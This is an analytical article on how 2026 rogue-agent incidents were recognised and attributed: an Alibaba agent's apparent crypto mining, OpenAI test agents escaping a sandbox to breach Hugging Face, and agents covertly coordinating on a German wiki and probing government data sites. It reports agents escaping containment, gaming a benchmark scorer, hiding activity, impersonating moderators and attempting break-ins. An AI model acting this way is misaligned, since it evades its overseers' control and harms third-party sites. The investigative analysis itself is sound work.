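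The evidence for mining is weaker than the headlines suggested. The firewall flagged traffic "consistent with" mining. The team says it observed GPUs being used to mine, but it mentions no mining program, account or coins. Axios titled its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), but the text describes an agent "attempting" to mine.

The agent may not have been ROME. The team blames reinforcement learning, which would point to ROME, but it describes the incident in a section about preparing training data. Other models, including Claude and a much larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced much of that data. A commenter on another LessWrong thread, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, noticed the discrepancy and suggested that one of these "teacher" models was responsible.

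The same thread quotes a post on X, said to be a follow-up from Alibaba, that differs from the report on almost every point.

| | *Let It Flow* | Follow-up post |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Unspecified, but did not call for mining or a tunnel | Security audit of a server with abnormal CPU usage |
| Mining | GPUs diverted from training | A simulated miner, built to create a suspicious process |
| Reach | Beyond the intended sandbox, with a tunnel to an outside address | Inside an isolated sandbox, with no outside effect |
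| Discovery | Alerts first treated as a conventional incident | Safety monitoring caught it immediately |

*Two accounts of the incident*

The task in the follow-up is at least realistic. Trend Micro notes that Alibaba Cloud publishes a guide to handling abnormal CPU usage on its Linux servers, and a hidden miner is a common cause. An agent asked to look for a hidden miner might well have created one itself. That would be stranger and less serious than an agent acquiring resources, but it would still count as rogue AI activity because nobody asked for a miner.

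The post could also describe only one of several episodes. The report is more believable about the mistaken first diagnosis, the point that matters most here, because it describes the team's steps in order and researchers have little reason to invent a wrong guess of their own. One reader ran the report through an AI-text detector, which flagged this passage as machine-written and most of the rest as human. People in the thread disagreed about how reliable such detectors are, and a researcher could have used a model to write up a real event.

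Several retellings gave the agent a motive. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The team wrote only that the behaviour emerged as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which could mean that mining served some purpose or that it was merely incidental. In *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, Live Science wrote that the agent had made no conscious decision, but also that the behaviour had not appeared in training, although the alerts came from the training servers.

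"On its own initiative" is a fair description if it means that nobody told the agent to mine, but a doubtful one if it means that the agent wanted money. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless step that happens to accompany a success, so an agent could pick up a habit of mining that serves no plan. The team could have checked whether training produced the behaviour by comparing how often it occurred early and late in the process. It published no such comparison, nor anything the model wrote while reasoning about the mining.

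## Hugging Face: an AI agent taken for an outside attacker's tool

Alibaba held both the firewall's alerts and the agent's records. When Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026, it had the alerts but another company had the agents' records, and for several days neither realised that they were looking at the same agents.

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The intruders were agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing on ExploitGym. This is a standard set of test problems that measures how well an agent can attack flawed software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do, and it relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox, took over a server elsewhere, and used it to break into Hugging Face.

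| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | | Agents run their first commands on the outside server |
| 11–13 | Agents enter internal systems on Saturday; staff cut them off on Monday | Staff don't notice |
| 16 | Announces a break-in by an AI agent | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its own network |
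| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and makes the connection |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 | Publishes a technical timeline | |

*What each company did and when*

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published longer reports on 26 August.

### The first disclosure

In its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face correctly reported that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Its staff had found many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The software behind them looked like a harness for security research (a harness is the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it). Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

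The company did not know which model the agents used, but considered "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and a user jailbreaks it by tricking it into ignoring its safety rules. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safety training. Both possibilities require someone outside the developer to gain access to a model, get around its restrictions and direct it at a target.

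Neither description fits what happened. The agents did run on their developer's systems, but nobody had jailbroken them. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself. The model that did most of the work was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face's post doesn't mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test.

Other phrases in the post also imply a person. Hugging Face wrote of "the attacker's agents", as if the agents belonged to someone. It warned that AI tools lower the cost of running a long campaign, which matters mainly to whoever pays for it. It also said the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", a set of rules that a provider's customers agree to.

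This may be reading too much into a few words. "Attacker" is the usual term for whoever is behind an intrusion, and Hugging Face never claimed to know who that was. Its sentence about the two kinds of model was a complaint about safety restrictions. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused much of the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from a hacker. These models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and pointed out that the intruder had faced no such restrictions.

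Hugging Face published an incomplete list of possibilities for the model involved. This was not a false attribution, but it could still have misdirected an investigation. Investigators who suspect a jailbroken hosted model will ask the big AI companies to look for a customer abusing the service. A search of customer accounts would have missed these agents because they came from an internal test.

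The word "autonomous" later caused some confusion. On 23 July, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that Hugging Face had suspected an AI agent "acting on its own". That is close to what happened, but it goes further than the original post. An agent can act autonomously, without anyone approving each step, and still be following a person's orders, as in the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

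### Suspects between 16 and 21 July

Nobody seems to have publicly named a culprit in those five days. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* that the company had not said who was behind the attack or which model was used. Axios expected more attacks of this kind as "both nation-state hackers and cybercriminals" built their own AI tools. It accused neither group of this attack, but it mentioned no other kind of attacker. The headline of *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called the incident a "cyberattack powered by an AI agent", which makes the agent sound like somebody's tool. In an undated comment under Hugging Face's own post, someone wondered how "they" were doing it with open weights.

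The views of law enforcement are unknown. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation as saying that Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

A human-directed AI attack was a sensible default explanation, because the Chinese campaign had a state behind it and security firms had been predicting that criminals would follow. But this default could have become dangerous if the evidence had pointed abroad. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, which he thought would have caused an international crisis. He was writing after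 the cause was known, but between 16 and 21 July, a Chinese company's server name in the logs could easily have looked like proof of a state attack, even if the company had been as unaware of its agents' actions as OpenAI was.

OpenAI's own reaction best shows how far people were from identifying the cause. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

### When OpenAI found out

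Early accounts disagree about when OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, when staff searching internal logs found clues over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were.

OpenAI (2026) had given a different impression in its announcement of 21 July. Directly after describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, the company wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had spotted the break-in by itself. The security company Vectra AI described the discovery that way in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, writing that both teams "caught the activity independently".

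According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests on 19 July to the systems that control permissions on OpenAI's own network. Agents had made those requests that day, nearly a week after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The link between the two investigations emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's online account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk that OpenAI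 gave at the Black Hat security conference.

OpenAI therefore did discover an attack internally, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, but it was a different attack, on OpenAI's own network. Reuters had the main point right, though its sources may have been wrong that the companies first communicated around 20 July, since OpenAI had already been in touch on 17 July about its data.

This account relies on OpenAI's own statements about what its staff knew, which the outside investigators did not examine. But it is credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. A company inventing a story would be unlikely to say that it had asked the victim, Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

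OpenAI noticed first, in the sense that its staff saw agents misbehaving before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded that server, responders found that somebody had taken it over with administrator rights. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the Hugging Face attack began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier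 response.

The responders on 27 June correctly identified the cause as misbehaving agents, but they underestimated what the agents would do next. Three weeks later, when Hugging Face announced a break-in by unidentified AI agents, that knowledge should have led OpenAI to suspect its own agents. The people who read the announcement may not have known about the earlier misbehavior. OpenAI writes that in early July, the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents.

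### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's announcement established who was responsible, but the reason for the intrusion took longer to work out and is still disputed. Hugging Face concluded in its timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI gave the same explanation in July and August.

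*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reached a different conclusion. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

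About 1,200 agents had found the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many had been given a task that could not be solved as set. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

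The agents didn't trust this shortcut because, from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they expected the automatic scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

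This account has better evidence than the stolen-answers story because it draws on what the agents wrote as they decided to join. Some of the files the agents left behind also fit it. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study of those files by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes material the agents copied from an earlier AI agent's security test, including the grader's feedback. Still, there were far too many transcripts for three people to read, and Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable. The two motives also overlap, since an archive of benchmark files might contain both answers and scoring code.

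Under either motive, the agents acted without authorisation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that the AI had not gone rogue, because people had switched off the safeguards and the system had followed its prompt. His point about the safeguards is fair, but his point about the prompt is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the prompt, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had told the agents to attack the software in the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the Hugging Face attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals.

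### Clues that were there before OpenAI spoke

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI had carried out the attack, but not whether it was working for anyone. A clue could help answer that only if it was more likely to come from an agent acting without orders than from one sent by a criminal or a government.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Most of the actions failed. Their number is strong evidence that an AI carried them out but, like the speed of the commands, it can't show whether anyone gave the orders. A criminal's agent would fail about as often, because it would lose almost nothing from a failed attempt.

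The agents also worked inefficiently. HiddenLayer found that they had written the same login routine at least three times and had guessed file names one after another when a single listing would have shown them all. A person watching the operation might have stopped this, so it is weak evidence that nobody was supervising. It doesn't show that nobody gave the order, because criminals can start a swarm of agents and leave it running unattended.

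The dry runs are a better clue, though an ambiguous one. Cloud services let a user do a dry run, which tests a command without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, one of the writers of Hugging Face's timeline, said that the agent had sent every destructive command to the cloud service as a dry run. Forlini quotes him as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This makes a saboteur less likely. It is only weak evidence against a spy, who wants to stay hidden, or an extortionist who is still finding out what is possible before making a demand. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access after little more than two days, so no one could know what they would have done next. The agents were also not always careful. They started programs with full control of the machines they ran on, and altered a private code repository to see whether the company's automatic systems would run their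 change. A reasonable investigator who saw only the dry runs might have suspected a security researcher who had gone too far, which is closer to the truth than a gang but still assumes a human was in charge.

The search for benchmark material is the strongest behavioural clue. HiddenLayer recovered a tool that searched Hugging Face's systems for the names of the benchmark suite and the group that publishes its grading service. An outside attacker could sell customer records or passwords, but would probably find few buyers for the workings of a cybersecurity test, which are most obviously useful to whoever is taking it.

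An example with invented numbers shows how much the agents' searches could have mattered. Suppose that, before looking at the searches, an investigator puts the odds of an escaped test against a human-directed AI attack at 1 to 500. Suppose also that an agent taking the test would search for the benchmark's name half the time, and an agent working for criminals or a state would do so one time in 200. Finding such a search would multiply the odds by 100 (0.5 divided by 0.005), raising them to 1 to 5. Those odds are too low for an accusation but high enough to justify asking the few companies likely to run such a test whether they had lost track of an agent.

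The figure of one half relies on hindsight, like the one for the dental clinics. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a person wanted the benchmark files, such as a developer hoping to inflate its scores. That explanation would fit the search just as well. It is somewhat weaker because a company running the test already has the scoring program and doesn't need to break in for it, but someone outside such a company might.

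HiddenLayer's researchers are more sceptical about what the files can show. The agents' tools did much more than look for test material. They could also list everything in the company's cloud account and look through backup copies of its disks. HiddenLayer sees nothing in the files themselves that distinguishes these tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. One search is therefore not enough to infer a harmless purpose. It is still a clue, because an attacker who wanted everything would have little reason to look for the name of a grading service.

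Hugging Face had a related clue from the outside server that the agents used as a base. The server's owner was using it to run CyberGym tasks, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. Those logs included submissions to an evaluation. The submissions prove little on their own, because anyone who hijacked a machine built for evaluations would leave similar records. They also add little to the benchmark search, because the two clues overlap.

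It is unclear how much of this Hugging Face could have worked out by 16 July. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. By noze's account, an ordinary scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encryption key. HiddenLayer's evidence was easier to reach because the agents had put it in two public repositories on Hugging Face's site, where anyone could have opened the files on 11 July. But HiddenLayer's study came out on 31 July, when its researchers knew what to look for.

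The name of OpenAI's server could have been the most direct clue. OpenAI writes that the name had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation by 20 July, but doesn't say when Hugging Face found it or how its staff interpreted it. The name alone would not have identified a culprit, because OpenAI could have looked like another victim or the unwitting host of a customer's attack. But any of these interpretations would have justified calling OpenAI, and mentioning the server in that call would have led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym runs.

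OpenAI called only because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face might have identified the source by itself within a few more days, because the intrusion was large and noisy enough to provide plenty of evidence and a strong reason to keep investigating.

CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes some of this activity. On 26 May, agents in a different test found six users' access tokens (a kind of password for software) exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July break-in. To anyone who noticed it in May, a repository created with leaked tokens and without the account owner's knowledge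 would have looked just like ordinary account theft.

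## DseWiki: agent messages cleared away as unwanted edits

Hugging Face at least knew that an AI had attacked it. That spring, other OpenAI agents had filled an old German-language wiki with thousands of messages, and for about three months nobody outside OpenAI seems to have realised what the messages were.

DseWiki is a site for German-speaking programmers that, like Wikipedia, let anyone edit its pages. It dates from 2001 and was largely inactive when the agents arrived, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts it from Graz in Austria, though most reports called it a German website.

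The agents were answering timed research questions, such as a wage figure from US census data or an education statistic from the OECD. OpenAI had apparently meant them only to read the web, but they found ways to leave text on older sites. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why they did this. After an unhurried first round, the time limits fell from 65 seconds per answer to as little as 13. Later groups of agents also got the same questions as earlier ones, so an earlier agent's post could contain the answer a later one needed. One agent posted the figure for a question about Nevada that had a 17-second limit, and another wrote that it had given the same figure instantly.

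Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, calls this a web research benchmark, which fits the messages much better than the explanation published the day the story broke. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described it as probably a test of hacking ability, which is unlikely given the questions.

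| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and begins deleting |
| 16 June | Posting surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Someone visits DseWiki from an OpenAI address for the first time |
| 22 June | Posting stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on another topic |
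| 4 September | Reuters and the researchers who found the messages publish |

*The main events on DseWiki, from Willison's summary of the researchers' report and a chronology by the software developer Kenneth DeGraff*

News reports gave different totals for the messages, mostly because they counted different things. According to Cornelißen, the researchers' figure of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis between 11 May and 2 July. Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 edits is for DseWiki alone. The researchers' published data contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki. Ars Technica and ICT Business both assigned all 18,000 to DseWiki, which doesn't fit the other figures. Even the smallest count is large for DseWiki, where the agents created about 4,584 pages and people had written 2,640 in 25 years.

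### What the moderator was deleting

For weeks, the moderator deleted pages by hand every evening. At the peak this removed about 100 pages a day, while the agents added about 400. The agents' lists of links replaced the wiki's home page nine times, and somebody restored it each time. On 19 June an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and warned the others. Agents then began making backup copies with titles starting with ZZZ.

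It isn't clear what the people at the wiki thought was happening. Leitner confirmed to the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the site was his, Cornelißen reports. On 4 September he posted a notice that AI agents had been heavily active on DseWiki in recent months, and that anyone who wanted to edit now needed a password from him. By then the researchers had identified the cause. Neither Leitner nor the moderator seems to have said publicly what they took the edits for in June. Reuters treats DseWiki's operator as someone other than Leitner, and could not reach that person. The description of the posts as "spam" in Willison's timeline is Willison's own.

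The moderator deleted pages one at a time and left the wiki open to everyone, which is how people treat a nuisance they expect to pass. No one at the wiki is reported to have written to OpenAI in June. But this is weak evidence of what the moderator believed, because someone who had correctly guessed that the posts came from AI agents would still have wanted them gone.

### Why the names didn't help

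The agents hardly hid who they were. Roughly half of the about 3,700 names they used suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and others contained the word "agent". Given these names, it seems strange that nobody raised the alarm.

One reason is that anyone can type any name on an open wiki, so a name doesn't prove who made an edit. An ordinary link spammer has little reason to sign as OpenAI, so the names should have made plain spam seem less likely. But they do almost nothing to rule out a prankster, or someone running their own agents who wanted to sound official.

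The names were also misleading. "OpenAIResearcher" sounds like an employee doing a job, so a moderator who believed it would have concluded that a person at OpenAI was using the wiki for some rude experiment. The moderator would have identified the right company without realizing that an AI agent had written the posts and that OpenAI hadn't asked for them.

It is unclear whether anyone read the messages. They were mostly links and figures in English, posted on a German site far faster than one person could clear them. That looks like link spam, which old wikis attract anyway, and a moderator with hundreds of pages to get through can delete them by title. In June, the Hugging Face break-in was still a month away, so a moderator had much less reason to suspect that a big AI company had lost track of its own agents.

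The backup pages were a better clue than the names. A simple spam program posts its links and moves on. It would be unlikely to work out the order of a moderator's deletions and warn others about it, so a moderator who noticed the ZZZ pages had good reason to suspect something more sophisticated. But people running a spam campaign, or an agent working for them, could also have spotted the pattern. The pages suggest an AI rather than an ordinary bot, but they don't show whether anyone was directing it.

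### How the researchers found it

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen wrote the report that made the case public. Von Arx runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. The four had no tip about DseWiki. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the open web for traces left by other AI agents.

The web is too large to search page by page, so the researchers first worked out where an agent with limited access could leave a message. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which listed suitable kinds of software, including forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to ask for well-known examples of each kind. The second wiki program on the list was UseModWiki, and Cornelißen notes that DseWiki runs on one of its offshoots. The researchers found the messages in late August.

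Although the moderator had been looking at the evidence for weeks and the researchers had never seen the site, the researchers had an advantage. They considered a rogue agent as a possible cause from the start and asked what traces it would leave. They also had time and did not have to clean up the wiki.

A search like this finds only agents that behave as the searchers expect. It would miss agents that left no readable text or used a kind of site that neither the researchers nor Kimi thought of. The discovery therefore shows that at least one large case had gone unnoticed, but it can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

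### Linking the posts to OpenAI

The researchers told Reuters that they recognised AI agents by their speed and their intense focus on the sort of technical question that AI companies use in tests. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter list the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Besides the names, they cite public server logs showing that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure is a weak clue, because a great many other companies use it too.

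The strongest outside evidence is the timing of the halt. DeGraff's chronology has an OpenAI address first opening DseWiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably seen the wiki and shut the agents down. Posting had gone on for about 30 days, so if the visit and the halt were unrelated, the chance of the halt falling on the next day would be about one in thirty. That is only a rough guide, since the test might have been due to finish that week anyway. The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July also counts against this explanation, unless it came from a separate batch of agents that nobody had stopped.

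A visit from a company's address could come from an employee, another of the company's agents, or an automatic check. But the researchers also saw repeated visits afterwards, which they took to be from OpenAI employees, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then called the "wiki incident" an example of misalignment in a statement on X. Misalignment means that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. This makes DseWiki a fairly clear case of rogue AI activity, in which agents overstepped a task they had been given. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI had wanted the agents to write on the open internet or coordinate with one another.

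### Ten weeks of silence

If the visit on 21 June was what it looks like, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki more than ten weeks before the public did. OpenAI hasn't said when it found out. Reuters' sources said only that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. These accounts could both be true, because an engineer may stop a misbehaving test without anyone senior hearing about it. Something similar happened in June, when OpenAI's responders dealt with an earlier message board but its leaders didn't see why it mattered.

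OpenAI had at least one good occasion to mention the wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar had asked the company, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases. On 31 August, OpenAI sent a three-page reply to an inquiry from Congress about Hugging Face. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays DeGraff's finding that the reply covered everything else in one footnote, which mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but didn't name DseWiki.

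OpenAI argued that the wiki didn't belong in a report on Hugging Face because the two were unrelated. The researchers also think that these were separate groups of agents, which supports that argument but doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki separately. The company said that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents, and in September it promised a framework of its own.

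Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison couldn't see why the company would attempt a cover-up when the evidence was on public websites. But the evidence had been there since May and outsiders didn't recognise it until late August, so silence had been effective until then.

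No American law required OpenAI to report the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to Nolan. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

Leitner was among the last to hear from OpenAI. He told Reuters on 9 September that the company had not contacted him. A few hours after Reuters presented its latest findings to OpenAI, he received an unsigned email about the incident. He said the email fell "considerably short" of what he had expected.

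### The volunteers' search for more sites

After the researchers published the messages, other people could look for the same agents elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he was sharing new sites within hours. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that coordinates on the chat service Discord.

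| Who counted | Sites besides DseWiki |
|---|---|
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 |
| Kenneth DeGraff | 21 |
| Von Arx's group | 23 |
| The researchers' public list on 10 September | 29 |

*Counts from the week after the story broke; they overlap and can't be added together*

More than half of the entries on the public list are wikis, and most of the rest are link shorteners. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Someone also published more than 80 nearly empty packages on RubyGems, a public directory from which programmers install software. By DeGraff's count, this took a single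 afternoon.

The strength of the evidence varies widely from site to site. One of the best-supported finds is the link shortener of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. A link there from 2011 had received about one visit every two days for fifteen years, then received 54,250 on 18 June. DeGraff compared the web addresses recorded in the link's public statistics with the agents' posts on DseWiki and found 391 exact matches. Two unrelated groups would be very unlikely to produce the same 391 addresses by chance. A similar username or a question on the same subject is much weaker evidence, especially when a volunteer's AI agent was searching for resemblances.

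Most of the finds consist of only a few posts. Axios reported that many of them lacked independent confirmation and that most of the sites had not been traced to any company. Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups and could not verify each claim, though everyone it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites. The researchers marked which entries on their list came from volunteers and left out uncertain ones. OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used. It said a wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident.

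It is also too early to call the posts rogue AI activity when nobody has identified the operator. A hobbyist might have told an agent to post on an old wiki, and the result could look much the same.

### Spam or hacking

Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote on 9 September that the agents' behaviour "falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam". This seems right for most of the posts. DseWiki let anyone edit, so the agents didn't need to steal a password to write there. The known damage is that somebody lost hours of their time and the wiki is no longer open.

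Some of what the agents did was worse than spam. They discussed how to hide their behaviour and impersonate the wiki's moderators, and the researchers found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, considered this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. The agents also created at least 170 links on Vanderbilt's link shortener, which is meant only for approved organisations, and nobody has explained how they got in. They used other people's access keys to query the FBI's public crime statistics, and in four cases the key belonged to a private individual. Because the data was public, the researchers describe this as getting round limits on bots, not breaking into a private database.

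"Spam" also describes how much trouble the posts caused rather than their purpose. Spammers want people to click, but these posts were meant for other agents and would have worked just as well if no human had seen them.

For someone running an old wiki, the difference between spam and agent messages matters mainly because it changes whom to tell. Moderators usually delete spam, but this moderator's deletions could not keep up with the agents. An email to OpenAI on 2 June might have done more. It could have gone unread, or its reader could have assumed that a prankster was using the company's name. But OpenAI could have checked its developer logs for agents working on those questions two weeks before most of the edits appeared.

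## Government, university and Wikimedia sites: agent requests among ordinary bot traffic

The agents on DseWiki left text that anyone could read, but most requests to a website leave only a line in a server log with a time, an address and the page requested. In 2026, AI agents sent a great many such requests to sites that publish statistics. They were looking up ordinary facts, and they sometimes tried to break in when a site refused them.

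The best public evidence comes from urlquery.net, a security service for checking suspicious links. When a user submits a link, the service opens the page and reports what happened. Agents used it to reach pages they could not open directly, so their requests ended up in public records, where outsiders found them months later.

### Recognising agents in the scan records

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. The researchers had to infer the scans' origin from the requests themselves.

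One sign of an agent was persistence with a single question. On 6 March, an apparent agent requested Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into plain text, and then used a far more elaborate method. A determined person could have done the same, but from mid-April the same unusual method appeared in thousands of requests, many of them for data from the sources that the DseWiki agents were using. This traffic collapsed on the day the wiki posts stopped. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, and two unrelated groups would have had little reason to stop on the same day.

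The evidence from November 2025 is weaker: bursts of requests for Thai government data and historical statistics on theme parks, which a person with a simple script could also have sent. Cable and colleagues are less confident that agents sent these requests. They suggest that agents may have learned the behaviour over several training runs, first using the service to look things up, then to get past limits, and by May to attack. They say the evidence doesn't prove this. The same progression could appear if newer models replaced older ones, without any one model having learned it.

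Because the researchers relied partly on resemblance to the wiki agents, their method is better at finding OpenAI's agents than anyone else's agents. It also misses scans that users kept private.

### What the agents attempted and what they reached

The study names three targets of attempted hacking: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the public data site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that publishes health statistics. In each case the agents had an ordinary data-gathering task and turned to attacks when normal requests failed. They used well-known tricks, such as sending a database command where the site expected a search term. The attacks were few, and the researchers saw no evidence that any worked, though they could not rule out that the agents had succeeded in some other way.

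On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. In the transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he identifies the site as the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Cable and colleagues added a note that this incident probably overlapped with their AIHW case, which they call part of the first reported instance of agents hacking a government. But the Medicare portal is a different site, run by another agency, Services Australia.

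Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's later account of four Australian systems. That account and the Transluce study together show fairly well which attempts failed and which succeeded.

| Site | Date in 2026 | What the agents obtained | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No sign that the attacks worked | None established |
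| Data USA | 28 May | No sign that the attacks worked | Inferred from targets, tactics and timing |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the agent also wrote files | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| AIHW | 20–21 June | Apparently public statistics; attempts to bypass controls failed | Confirmed by OpenAI |
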